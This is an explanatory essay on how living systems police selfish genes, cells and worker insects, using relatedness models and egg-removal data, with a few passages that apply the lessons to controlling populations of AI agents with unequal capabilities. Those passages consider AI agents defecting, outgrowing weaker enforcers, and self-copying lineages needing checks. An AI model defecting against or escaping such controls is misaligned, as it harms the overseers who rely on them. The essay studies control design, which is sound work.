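# Biological policing of selfish elements and the control of AI populations with unequal capabilities

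## What are selfish elements, and what does policing them mean?

Living things consist of smaller units that once reproduced on their own. Genes work together in genomes, genomes in cells, cells in bodies and, among ants, bees, wasps and termites, bodies in colonies. The parts still copy themselves, and a part that does so faster than its neighbours can spread even when this harms the whole. Biologists call a gene, cell or individual a selfish element if it raises its own transmission at the expense of the larger unit it belongs to. The word "selfish" describes only this effect and doesn't imply a motive.

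Policing is action by members of a group that removes the gain another member would get from selfish behaviour. Honeybee workers, for instance, destroy eggs laid by other workers. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) surveyed cooperative systems from genomes to partnerships between species and found mechanisms that suppress selfishness at every level. They also built mathematical models of different systems. In every model, selfish variants spread and damaged the group when there was no enforcement. When the models allowed enforcement, it evolved under a wide range of conditions, though less readily where it was a greater burden on the enforcers. They acknowledge that the survey can include only species in which someone has looked for these mechanisms.

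Companies now run AI programs in groups of thousands, and these groups may also need a way to police their members. Biology provides a very long record of which methods have worked among the parts of living things and which have failed.

### Selection at several levels

Natural selection acts on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences. Genes, cells, individuals and groups can all do this at once, so a variant can spread at one level and do harm at the next.

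Some house mice carry a clear example of a selfish element, the *t* haplotype, which is a block of genes on chromosome 17 inherited as one unit. A male with one copy would be expected to pass it to half his offspring. According to Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, he passes it to between 90 and 100 per cent, because sperm with the block outcompete sperm without it. (Meiotic drive is when a gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm.) But a mouse that inherits two copies dies or is sterile, depending on the version of the block. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that carriers had litters of about four pups with other carriers, compared with about seven with non-carriers. Competition among mice therefore works against the block's advantage among sperm, and in wild populations anywhere from none to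 about 30 per cent of mice carry it.

A tumour is the same kind of conflict, but among the cells of a body. A mutation that releases a cell from the normal limits on division gives that cell more descendants than its neighbours, and may kill the body. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe cancers as "short-sighted" cheats because a tumour's cells usually die with their host, along with any adaptations they have evolved. The mouse *t* haplotype, by contrast, passes from parent to offspring, so selection can refine it over many generations. A few cancers, including one in dogs and one in Tasmanian devils, do pass between animals, and these show adaptations for avoiding the host's defences.

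Among individuals, the standard example is the egg-laying worker bee. Honeybee workers do not mate, but they have ovaries, and unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, so a worker can have sons. The colony may lose labour as a result. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) cites evidence from social insects that the prospect of laying male eggs affects how much workers work, and that some workers leave their own colony to produce males in others.

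### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The harder thing to explain is why most workers do not lay. The biologist W. D. Hamilton supplied the answer in the 1960s: a gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other bodies. How well this works depends on relatedness, written $r$, which measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1 between members of a clone, 0.5 between full siblings in most animals, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0 between strangers. (In models of groups, $r$ is a slope: it gives how steeply the average genotype of the group rises with the genotype of the individual.)

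Hamilton's rule, as Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, states it, is that selection favours a helpful act when

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper and $b$ the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Suppose an animal gives up two offspring and thereby enables its full sister to raise five more. Then $rb$ is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2, and the behaviour spreads. If the recipient is a half-sister, $rb$ is only 1.25 and the same behaviour dies out.

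An insect worker rears siblings instead of offspring of her own, so Bourke includes relatedness on both sides of the inequality, and helping spreads when $b\,r_{sib} > c\,r_{off}$. If the queen has mated with a single male, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. The two relatedness values then cancel, and helping spreads if a worker can rear even slightly more siblings than offspring.

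Members of such a family can agree on one decision and still conflict over others. A female larva, for example, could grow into either a queen or a worker. If she becomes a worker, a sister may become a queen in her place, and the larva gives up offspring of her own ($r$ = 0.5) for nieces and nephews ($r$ = 0.25, or 0.375 in bees, ants and wasps, whose males have no father). Every larva faces this trade-off, but the colony needs few queens. Family members also conflict over who lays the male eggs. A worker honeybee is related to her son by 0.5 and to her brother by 0.25, so she does better by producing her own sons if the others don't stop her.

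Very high relatedness does not remove the problem either. Howe and colleagues explain that the relevant relatedness is at the particular gene that causes the behaviour. A new mutation in one cell of a body has no copies in the other cells, so $r$ is 0 at that spot in the genome, however closely the cells match everywhere else. A tumour can therefore arise in a body whose cells are almost perfect clones. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, free-living cells gather to build a fruiting body, and those that form its stalk die without reproducing. Average relatedness in natural groups is 0.98, but the remaining difference still allows selfish traits, such as a bias towards becoming a spore and leaving other cells to form the stalk.

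### Shared interest, prevention and policing

Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, in which the parties would do best under different outcomes, from actual conflict, in which they fight, cheat or eat each other's eggs. Shared interests, prevention and policing can each keep the parts of a group cooperating. If the parts share the same interests, there is no potential conflict. If their interests differ, prevention can stop potential conflict from becoming actual, and policing can limit conflict by leaving defectors with no net benefit.

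Shared interest means that a part gains nothing by defecting. The cells of an early embryo share an interest because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A cell that will never contribute to offspring loses nothing, because the cells that do contribute carry identical genes. Biologists often extend this idea to the genes of a single body, which share its fate, but Ågren and colleagues think this "same boat" argument is much weaker than people assume. Sexual reproduction moves genes into new lineages every generation, so a gene can spread while lowering the fitness of every body it passes through. About half of the human genome consists of transposable elements, which are sequences that copy themselves from place to place in the DNA. A common fate does give the parts a reason to enforce cooperation. In Ågren and colleagues' model of replicating molecules inside a cell, shared interest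 produced little cooperation by itself, but it was enough to make enforcement evolve, and cooperation then rose to high levels.

Prevention means that the part cannot defect, however much it would gain. Every female honeybee larva can become a queen, but a queen needs more food than a worker, and the adult workers control the food. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* describes how they give most larvae too little food to become queens and rear only a few on royal jelly in special large cells. Workers of the tropical *Melipona* bees lack this control because their queens are no bigger than workers, so limiting a larva's food doesn't stop it from becoming a queen. In some stingless bees, the group that includes *Melipona*, around a fifth of the female larvae emerge as queens, and the workers immediately kill them. The colony has by then used food to raise these queens, and it loses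 the labour they would have provided as workers.

Policing leaves defection possible but makes it worth less than cooperating. Honeybee workers kill 99 per cent of the eggs that other workers lay. By the figures above, a worker's son is worth 0.5 to her, but a one per cent chance of survival reduces the egg's value to 0.005, compared with 0.25 for a brother whose egg the others leave alone. About 99.9 per cent of workers do not try to lay. This restraint evolved without any calculation by the bees, because over many generations workers that put their effort into the colony left more copies of their genes.

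Prevention needs less follow-up than policing. A larva without enough food needs no further watching, at least on this point, but policing works only as long as somebody can tell a worker's egg from a queen's and destroy the worker's. If either ability fails, workers are again tempted to lay. Kümmerli sets out the prediction that cooperation depends on more policing where relatedness is low, because close relatives restrain themselves.

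Ågren and colleagues use a wider word, enforcement, which takes in policing and many forms of prevention. Their definition starts from the selfishness that an individual experiences from its partners:

$$y(a) = \sum_i \beta_i(a)\, z_i(a)$$

Here $z_i$ is how selfishly partner $i$ behaves, $\beta_i$ is how much that partner's behaviour matters to the individual, and $a$ is the effort the individual puts into enforcement. An action counts as enforcement if more of it lowers $y$ and it evolved at least partly for that reason. The formula shows two ways to lower $y$. An individual can reduce $\beta$ by having less to do with bad partners, as the bobtail squid does when it keeps bacterial strains that grow without producing light out of the light organ where it houses glowing bacteria. An individual can also reduce $z$ by changing what a partner does, as when workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*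 physically hold down a nestmate that challenges the breeding female.

### Power

Honeybee and *Melipona* larvae have much the same interest in becoming queens, yet few honeybee larvae succeed and a great many *Melipona* larvae do. Because their interests are so similar, explaining the difference requires asking who has power, meaning the ability to impose an outcome on another party against its interest. *Reproductive conflicts in social animals* (Beekman, Komdeur and Ratnieks, 2003) brought the concept into this field because theorists were working out the best outcome for each party and then assuming which one was in control.

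Physical strength is often a poor guide to power. Male bonobos are larger than females, but *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that males gave way in 61 per cent of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities. The figure ranged from 18 to 100 per cent, depending on the community and the year. This variation made it possible to test explanations. Females directed 85 per cent of their coalitions against males, and they won more often in the communities and years in which they formed coalitions more often. The proportion of males in the group made no detectable difference. Neither did the number of females showing signs of fertility at the same time, although a higher number should have made it harder for any male to monopolise them. Coalitions are the best available explanation, but the evidence is correlational and comes from a small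 number of communities, and in one version of the statistical model their effect fell just short of significance.

A large group can also limit an individual's power without any alliance among its members. Bourke points out that a single individual in a large insect colony has less chance of dominating the others by force or of replacing the queen.

Information is a third source of power, and a lack of it can prevent conflict. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so her colony is a mixture of full and half-sisters. Workers would gain by raising their full sisters as the new queens, but they cannot reliably tell which larvae those are, so the potential conflict does not become actual conflict. The remaining source is control of something the other party needs, such as the food that honeybee workers give to larvae. A party that is weak in other ways may still escape this control. A *Melipona*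 larva is as helpless as any other grub, but it needs no extra food to become a queen, so the workers cannot use food to control whether it becomes one.

Power also affects how much enforcement burdens the enforcer. Ågren and colleagues describe two arrangements that keep this burden low. A single strong party can enforce, as the squid does with its bacteria, or a majority can, as in a bee colony, where each worker is no stronger than the worker whose egg she eats.

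### AI populations

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next steps and carries them out with tools, for example by writing and running code. An AI population is many such agents, whether copies of one model or different models, running at the same time and interacting. In September 2026, a large population worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that solved it involved about 10,000 agents running at once. Agents could message others in their group, and the work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 88 hours. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the question, then used another AI tool to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. When a further-trained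 version of the underlying model became available partway through, the staff moved the agents onto it. One agent's findings could therefore reach others as text, and the abilities of the whole population changed within days.

That speed weakens the comparison with biology. Worker bees that police and worker bees that lay eggs are sisters with the same body and equipment. When biological enforcement does involve a large difference in power, as in the squid, the enforcer is often the stronger side. Among AI agents, a capability gap, meaning a difference in what two agents can do, could favor either side. An upgrade that reached only some agents could leave the rest trying to restrain agents far more capable than themselves. Giving enforcers the advantage is also risky. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, point out that anyone powerful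 enough to punish cheats may also be powerful enough to extract resources from the people under their protection and do nothing in return. Do methods that evolved among parts of roughly similar power still work when some parts grow far stronger than others?

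## Why do worker bees and wasps destroy one another's eggs?

In a small nest, such as a bumblebee's, a queen can stop many of her workers from breeding, but a honeybee queen could not police a colony of up to 50,000 workers alone. Ratnieks explains in *Male Production* that policing by workers still functions at that size because the number of workers that might destroy eggs grows with the number that might lay them.

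What a worker gains by eating her sister's egg is less obvious. It depends partly on how many males the queen mated with, because bees inherit their genes in an unusual way.

### Brothers and nephews

Bees, ants and wasps are haplodiploid. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set, from their mother, so all of a male's sperm carry the same genes.

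A worker's relatedness to a relative is the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene as one picked at random from her. Her son receives one of her two copies at random, so the chance is 1/2. Her brother has the same copy only if she got it from the queen (1/2) and the queen also passed it to him (1/2), so the chance is 1/4.

A worker's relatedness to her sisters depends on whether they share a father. If she inherited a gene from her father, all his other daughters have it too, because he had only one set of genes to pass on. If she inherited it from the queen, each sister has a 1/2 chance of having it. Full sisters are therefore related by 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and half-sisters, who share only the queen, by 1/4. A sister passes on half of her genes to a son, so a full sister's son is related to the worker by 3/8 and a half-sister's son by 1/8.

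Now suppose that the queen mated with $k$ males and uses their sperm equally. In a large colony, a fraction $1/k$ of a worker's sisters are full sisters and the rest are half-sisters. Her average relatedness to the sons of other workers is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{3}{8} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4k}$$

A worker's average relatedness to her nephews, the sons of other workers, is 0.375 if the queen has had one mate, 0.25 if she has had two and 0.15 if she has had ten. Her relatedness to her brothers, the queen's sons, is always 0.25, because they have no fathers. On relatedness alone, a worker should therefore prefer nephews to brothers when the number of mates, $k$, is 1, be indifferent when it is 2, and benefit from policing when it exceeds 2, because policing replaces nephews with brothers.

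A honeybee worker is more closely related to her own sons (relatedness 0.5) than to the queen's sons or other workers' sons, so she would do best by laying eggs herself and destroying everyone else's.

The biologist C. K. Starr suggested in 1984 that workers in such colonies would stop one another from breeding, and Francis Ratnieks developed the idea into a full genetic model in 1988. The supporting evidence came in 1989, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*.

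### The egg-removal experiments

Ratnieks and Visscher chose honeybees for their 1989 experiments because honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. They took worker-laid eggs from colonies that had lost their queen and queen-laid eggs from colonies that still had one. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring cells of the type where bees rear males. They then put the comb in a part of another hive that its queen could not reach, and checked it at intervals.

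Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs had gone. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) give the totals after 24 hours: 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. More than half of the queen-laid eggs had also disappeared, so the raw losses exaggerate how much the bees discriminated. To correct for this, they define the effectiveness of policing as

$$P = 1 - \frac{w}{q}$$

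where $w$ and $q$ are the proportions of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs that survive. Here $w$ is 0.67 per cent and $q$ is 45 per cent, which makes $P$ 98.5 per cent.

Evidence from undisturbed eggs gives nearly the same figure, with a calculated effectiveness of 98.4 per cent for policing. Visscher bred colonies in which a gene for pale body colour made all the queen's sons pale, while half of any workers' sons would have the normal colour. After adjusting for the workers' sons that colour could not identify, he found 37 workers' sons in an effective sample of 28,980 males, or about one in 800. Workers lay around 7 per cent of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, so nearly all of the workers' eggs must die before adulthood.

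The bees in the test hive had not seen who laid the eggs, so they must have judged by the eggs themselves. Ratnieks and Wenseleers still listed how bees do this as an open question in 2008. Some workers, including those of the Cape honeybee, lay eggs that escape detection. Two findings count against the rival explanation that worker-laid eggs might often be dead and the bees might simply be clearing them out. Honeybees leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and colonies without a queen successfully raise large numbers of males from worker-laid eggs.

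### Relatedness or efficiency?

Comparing a worker's relatedness to her brothers and nephews leaves out how egg-laying affects the colony's work. A worker that lays eggs spends less time foraging and feeding larvae, and if many lay, the colony has more male eggs than it can rear. If these losses are large enough, destroying the eggs benefits a worker even when she is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers. This seems to be true of the European hornet, whose workers police even though queens usually mate once.

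If relatedness explains policing, workers should produce most of the males in species whose queens mate once, and very few in species whose queens mate many times. If efficiency explains it, the number of matings should make no difference. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested these predictions on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, using genetic data on who had produced the males. They allowed for shared ancestry, because closely related species may resemble each other by descent alone.

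The study found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced, and the slight trend was the opposite of what the relatedness explanation predicts. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of these they produced less than 10 per cent of the males. Comparisons between colonies of the same species also gave the explanation little support. Only the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* fitted it, with policing confined to colonies whose queen had mated more than once, and four species of ant contradicted it. In three of those ants, workers adjust the ratio of males to females according to relatedness, so they can apparently detect it but do not use it to decide whose sons to rear.

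This was a serious challenge, although Hammond and Keller estimated that their better analysis had only a little over a 60 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect. The sample was also lopsided, with only seven species outside the group of 43.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with data from 109 species, and Ratnieks reproduces their results. Workers policed one another in all 7 species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, compared with 7 of the 34 where they were not. On average, workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males in 15 species of the first kind and 14 per cent in 75 species where workers were more closely related to one another's sons. Both patterns held after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry among the species.

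The larger sample makes it hard to argue that relatedness is irrelevant, but it does not rule out efficiency. Even where relatedness favours workers' sons, queens still produce 86 per cent of the males on average, and workers police in a fifth of those species despite having no relatedness advantage in doing so. Hammond and Keller allowed that relatedness and colony efficiency might work together, which is the best reading of the evidence. Other factors probably add to the variation. Workers are three times as closely related to full sisters as to brothers, so destroying male eggs may let them rear more females with little waste, and in some wasps the workers that police also lay eggs of their own. In small nests the queen often does the policing, and she has reason to, since she is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to her workers' sons by 0.25.

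### Policing as a deterrent

Policing removes eggs, and it should also discourage workers from laying them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks examined this in nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the only ten species for which they had figures on relatedness, policing and the proportion of workers with active ovaries. The table lists five of them.

| Species | Average relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
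|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). More workers reproduced where they were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if workers held back for the sake of their kin. In colonies that had lost their queen, however, where policing stops, fewer workers reproduced when they were more closely related. Kinship does restrain workers, then, but in colonies with a queen, policing has a much larger effect.

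The correlation is based on only ten species and cannot exclude other causes. The comparison with queenless colonies helps, because it shows what workers of the same species do without policing. It also suggests that policing must be nearly perfect to deter workers from laying. In *D. saxonica*, nestmates destroy close to nine in ten worker-laid eggs, yet about as many workers have active ovaries as in queenless colonies. The same is true of a related wasp, *D. norwegica*, in which policing is 94 per cent effective.

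Theory gives some idea of how much laying to expect without policing. A worker that switches to laying gains a share of the colony's males for her own sons, and the colony loses her labour. As more workers switch, each one's share shrinks and the loss of another worker hurts more, until there is no further gain in switching. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that in a large colony the proportion of layers settles at

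$$\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the average relatedness among workers. After a single mating $r$ is 0.75, and 14 per cent of workers should lay. Honeybees have an $r$ of about 0.3, which gives 54 per cent. In queenless honeybee colonies the observed peak is 36 per cent, lower than predicted but some 500 times the figure for colonies with a queen.

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, use the word "acquiescence" for restraint that evolves because policing has made selfishness unprofitable. Their model starts with a colony in which no worker lays, and then one begins. Let $S$ be the survival of her eggs relative to the queen's, and let $q$ now stand for the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. The new layer replaces a fraction $S/q$ of the queen's sons with her own, and each replacement is worth 0.5 − 0.25 to her. If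 she does no work, a colony of $n$ workers produces $1/n$ fewer brothers and sisters. Laying therefore pays only if

$$\frac{S}{q}\,(0.5 - 0.25) > \frac{1}{n}\,(0.25 + r)$$

In a modelled honeybee colony with 35,000 workers, a $q$ of 25 and an $r$ of 0.3, laying is unprofitable for every worker once policing is more than 99.8 per cent effective. For a hornet colony of 400, the threshold is 97.7 per cent. Large colonies need stricter policing because one worker's labour is a smaller part of the total, so she loses less by giving it up.

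The measured figures do not match these thresholds well. Honeybee policing is about 98.5 per cent effective, and at that level the inequality implies that a lone layer would gain more than nine times what she loses. Far more workers should therefore lay eggs than do. Either the experiments underestimate how many worker-laid eggs die, or laying harms the colony by more than the lost labour, or something besides policing restrains the workers. The mismatch is reversed in hornets, whose policing slightly exceeds the threshold although almost 3 per cent of workers have active ovaries. The hornet policing estimate is imprecise because it rests on a trial in which one of 79 worker-laid eggs survived. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024) note that models based on relatedness have often predicted the direction of an effect correctly but, except for sex ratios, have seldom predicted its size.

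### Threats that rarely need carrying out

When deterrence works, punishment is rare, so observers may underestimate its importance. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, argues that the way to detect a hidden threat is to break the rule it enforces and observe the response. Wong and colleagues did this with a coral-dwelling goby that lives in groups ranked by size. In natural groups, each fish is clearly smaller than the one above it, and evictions are rare. When the researchers paired fish that were closer in size than any neighbours in the wild hierarchy, the larger fish drove out the smaller. In a second study, lower-ranking fish stopped feeding as they approached the size at which eviction becomes likely.

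Cant names three conditions for an effective threat. It must do the offender serious harm, it must fall on the right individual, and both sides must have information about when it will be carried out and with what result. Eviction meets all three among gobies, since an evicted fish has almost no chance of joining another group. The threat of eviction produces no detectable restraint among banded mongooses, where evicted females can often return and dominant females sometimes evict females that have not bred at all.

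Cant accepts the ten-species comparison as evidence that egg-eating deters workers from laying, although by these standards it should be a poor deterrent, since an egg takes little effort to produce and a worker that loses one can lay another. Part of the explanation may be that replacement eggs don't help if nestmates destroy nearly all of those too. Deterrence also doesn't require a worker to learn from her losses, because her restraint evolved. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that some ants use a more direct method: nestmates attack a laying worker until her ovaries shrink.

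### Who decides which larvae become queens?

Conflict over which larvae become queens also depends on whether workers can control the outcome. Honeybee workers can do so through food, but *Melipona* workers cannot. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004) report in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* that about 0.02 per cent of female honeybees become queens over a season, compared with 5 to 16 per cent of females in four *Melipona* species. Other *Melipona* counts go as high as 20 per cent.

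Honeybee larvae have more to gain from becoming queens than *Melipona* larvae do, so a weaker incentive does not explain the contrast. With $r$ at about 0.3, a honeybee larva that becomes a queen does so mostly at the expense of half-sisters. The model predicts that 56 per cent of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose, compared with 14 to 20 per cent in *Melipona*, whose queens mate once. Adult honeybee workers control the larvae's food, which is enough to reduce the 56 per cent to almost nothing, whereas a *Melipona* larva grows up sealed in a cell with its food.

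Kinship still has some influence on larvae that are free to choose whether to become queens. Surplus queens reduce the number of males the colony can rear, and this matters more to a larva if those males are nephews (relatedness 0.375) than if they are brothers (0.25). In *M. beecheii*, where all the males are the queen's sons, 15.8 per cent of females become queens. In *M. favosa*, where nearly all are workers' sons, only 5.1 per cent do. The two species in which queens and workers share the production of males fall in between, at 7.1 and 8.6 per cent. This order matches the prediction, but four species are a weak test.

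*Melipona* larvae keep developing into queens even though workers kill the surplus. The acquiescence model suggests this is because killing deters cheats only if it lowers their chances relative to those of legitimate competitors. *Melipona* colonies rear no separate class of legitimate queens, so the killing lowers every candidate's chances equally, and larvae still benefit from developing into queens.

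Another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, does have separate classes. Its workers rear full-sized queens in large cells, but a larva in an ordinary worker cell can evade the food control by becoming a dwarf queen. Wenseleers and colleagues report that dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies, because workers kill most of them and spare more of the large ones. From these figures, the researchers calculate that a dwarf's chance of survival is 4.6 per cent of a normal queen's. Only 0.6 per cent of the females in worker cells become queens, but the killing may not be the only deterrent, because dwarfs are also less fertile, which further lowers the reward for becoming one.

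## How does setting aside a germline limit selfish cell lineages?

Early in development, many animals set apart the few cells whose descendants will become eggs or sperm. These cells are the germline, and all the others are the soma. This early separation, called germline sequestration, is a form of prevention. A mutant skin cell has no route into the next generation, so no other cell has to find it and block it. Worker bees, by contrast, have to keep finding and eating one another's eggs.

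### From egg to adult

Sequestration is one of several features of development that reduce what a selfish cell can gain. The earliest is the single-cell bottleneck, in which each new body grows from one cell. The body's cells are then nearly identical and share an interest in its reproduction. The bottleneck also stops a selfish lineage from exploiting cooperative cells in one body after another, as it could if new bodies grew from clumps of mixed cells. When a selfish mutant is the only founder, every cell in the new body is selfish, and the body competes poorly with bodies made of cooperators.

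Howe and colleagues describe human mutations that make sperm-producing stem cells divide faster, so a growing share of a man's sperm carries them as he ages. A child who inherits such a mutation has it in every cell and develops a disorder. Selection therefore acts against the mutation in children, even though it spread within the father.

Next, the embryo separates its germline from the soma, so mutations that arise later in the soma cannot pass to offspring. In the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the founders of the germline are distinct after only four rounds of cell division. In mice this takes about six and a half days, and in humans several weeks. When experimenters removed the germline's precursors from eight-cell nematode embryos and 16-cell sea urchin embryos, the animals developed normally, but their gonads contained no eggs or sperm because no other cells could take over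 the role.

The remaining cells then differentiate, or take on specialised roles, many of them permanently. Some stop dividing and so cannot outgrow their neighbours. Others, such as those that renew the skin, keep dividing but produce only more somatic cells. In both cases, a somatic cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the germ cells that carry copies of them. A single gene can help to keep a cell in its role. In *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos describe how the gene *regA* does this in *Volvox*, a green alga that forms small swimming colonies, by suppressing the reproductive functions of somatic cells.

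In programmed cell death, or apoptosis, a damaged or surplus cell breaks itself down in a controlled way, so it cannot gain from staying alive. Among clones, this is not a genetic sacrifice, because the surviving cells carry the same genes. In developing fruit flies, healthier cells routinely replace weaker ones, which Howe and colleagues call competition without conflict. The safeguard fails if a mutation disables the death programme.

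### Buss's argument and the Michod–Roze model

The biologist Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that conflict among cells produced much of this machinery. He treated the cell lineages in a body as competing populations, where one can gain by limiting another's replication. If a mutation makes a lineage turn into germline slightly earlier than usual, that lineage gets into the eggs or sperm ahead of its competitors, and every cell of the resulting offspring carries the mutation. If this happens repeatedly, the germline separates from the rest of the body earlier and earlier, provided that early separation does the body little harm.

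Richard Michod and Denis Roze modeled the idea mathematically. Their *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) claims that traits which reduce conflict must evolve before a group of cells can become an individual. Michod's *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (2022) reviews the models and works through a case from the 1997 version.

Each body in the model grows from a single cell. One gene has a cooperative version and a defecting version. Cooperative cells help the body leave more offspring but divide more slowly than defectors. At each division, a cooperative cell may mutate into a defector. The model has no reverse mutation, because a mutation is much more likely to break a complex trait than to restore it. A second gene, the modifier, can shorten the period in which germline cells divide.

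In the worked case, the mutation rate $\mu$ is 0.003 per division and defectors divide 1.1 times as fast as cooperators. The soma grows for 40 units of time, but the modifier limits the germline to 5. These figures are enough for a rough calculation of what happens inside one body. Let $R_t$ be the number of defectors per cooperator after $t$ units. If cooperators double in number once per unit, then

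$$R_{t+1} = \frac{2^{1.1}R_t + 2\mu}{2(1-\mu)}$$

The top line adds new mutants to the descendants of existing defectors, and the bottom line is the number of cells that still cooperate. Starting from a single cooperative cell, 41 per cent of cells are defectors after 40 units, compared with 1.7 per cent after 5. Michod's own results are similar. As the modifier spreads, the average loss of cooperation within such bodies falls from about 0.4 to near zero. The cooperative version's share of the whole population rises from almost nothing to more than 90 per cent.

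The modifier spreads because a body that has it passes on more cooperative germ cells, and the modifier is inherited along with the cooperative genes. Mutation constantly turns cooperators into defectors, so the cooperative genes can persist only if bodies that carry them leave more offspring. If defectors have too great an advantage, cooperation disappears from the population and the modifier has nothing to protect. Michod's model can replace the modifier with policing, in which cells spend time and energy monitoring their neighbours, but this uses up some of the body's gain from cooperation.

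The worked case depends heavily on its mutation rate, which is far higher than the usual rate for a single gene. With a rate of one in a million, the same calculation gives 0.02 per cent defectors after 40 units, so a germline would have little to prevent. Real bodies have many genes whose failure could produce a defector, so the true figure may lie between these two cases. Michod describes the models as heuristic.

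Some of the benefit is also unrelated to selfishness. If defectors divided no faster than cooperators, mutation alone would still turn 11 per cent of cells into defectors after 40 units and 1.5 per cent after 5. A germline that divides less also protects offspring from ordinary copying errors, so the model cannot show which of the two benefits drove the germline's evolution.

### Inheritance and growth are separate problems

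Setting aside a germline stops a selfish somatic lineage from reaching the offspring, but the lineage can still grow and kill the body. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) distinguishes limits on how much a lineage multiplies from limits on what it passes on, and recommends checking each separately in AI systems that copy themselves.

Policing deals with both problems in honeybees, because over many generations it has also made workers less likely to lay eggs. But a tumour's mutations usually arise afresh in each body, so selection has had no chance to remove them in earlier generations. Once they arise, the faster-dividing cells immediately become more common.

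Sequestration does, however, give the body's defences a long-term advantage that most tumours lack. The genes behind those defences pass through the germline, so selection can improve them over thousands of generations. Howe and colleagues add that conditions inside a tumour vary so much from place to place and over time that selection doesn't consistently favour the same traits. They expect tumours to arise where the defences are weakest. These defences include tumour-suppressor genes, the confinement of stem cells to particular sites, and an immune system that attacks abnormal cells. Unlike sequestration, they have to keep working throughout life, which makes them more like the honeybees' policing.

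### Did conflict cause the early germline?

Many organisms do not set aside a germline early. A plant's growing tips produce leaves and stems for years before some of their cells form pollen and eggs. Sponges, corals and the freshwater polyp *Hydra* keep stem cells that can contribute to either soma or germline. Some laboratory strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* have reproduced only by splitting in two for decades, without a single-cell bottleneck or an early germline, and seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. These strains cast some doubt on the view that a complex body needs these safeguards, although biologists have rarely looked for selfish lineages in such animals.

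Which organisms count as having a germline is open to dispute. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos count any cell lineage as germline if its genes can reach later individuals, wherever it sits in the body. They cite a 2025 study that looked at the group of fungi that includes mushrooms and found lower mutation rates in the lineages that form spores than in the surrounding soma. Those fungi may therefore protect a germline without setting one aside in the embryo the way a nematode does.

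Buss argued that plants can do without an early germline because their cells have rigid walls and cannot move around, so a selfish lineage stays in one place and does limited damage. But sponges and corals also lack an early germline, and their cells have no such walls.

A more basic objection is that the single-cell bottleneck may already provide most of the protection against selfish lineages. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016) point out in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* that a selfish mutant can exploit cooperative cells for only one generation, since any offspring that inherits the mutation consists entirely of mutant cells. They conclude that selfish competition could have produced the germline only under narrow conditions, if at all.

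Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, looked for the effects of both safeguards across 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. If conflict limits complexity, lineages with stronger safeguards should have more cells or more kinds of cell. Those with an early germline did have more cell types for their size, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers left animals out. A strict bottleneck in every generation made no detectable difference to the number of cells or cell types.

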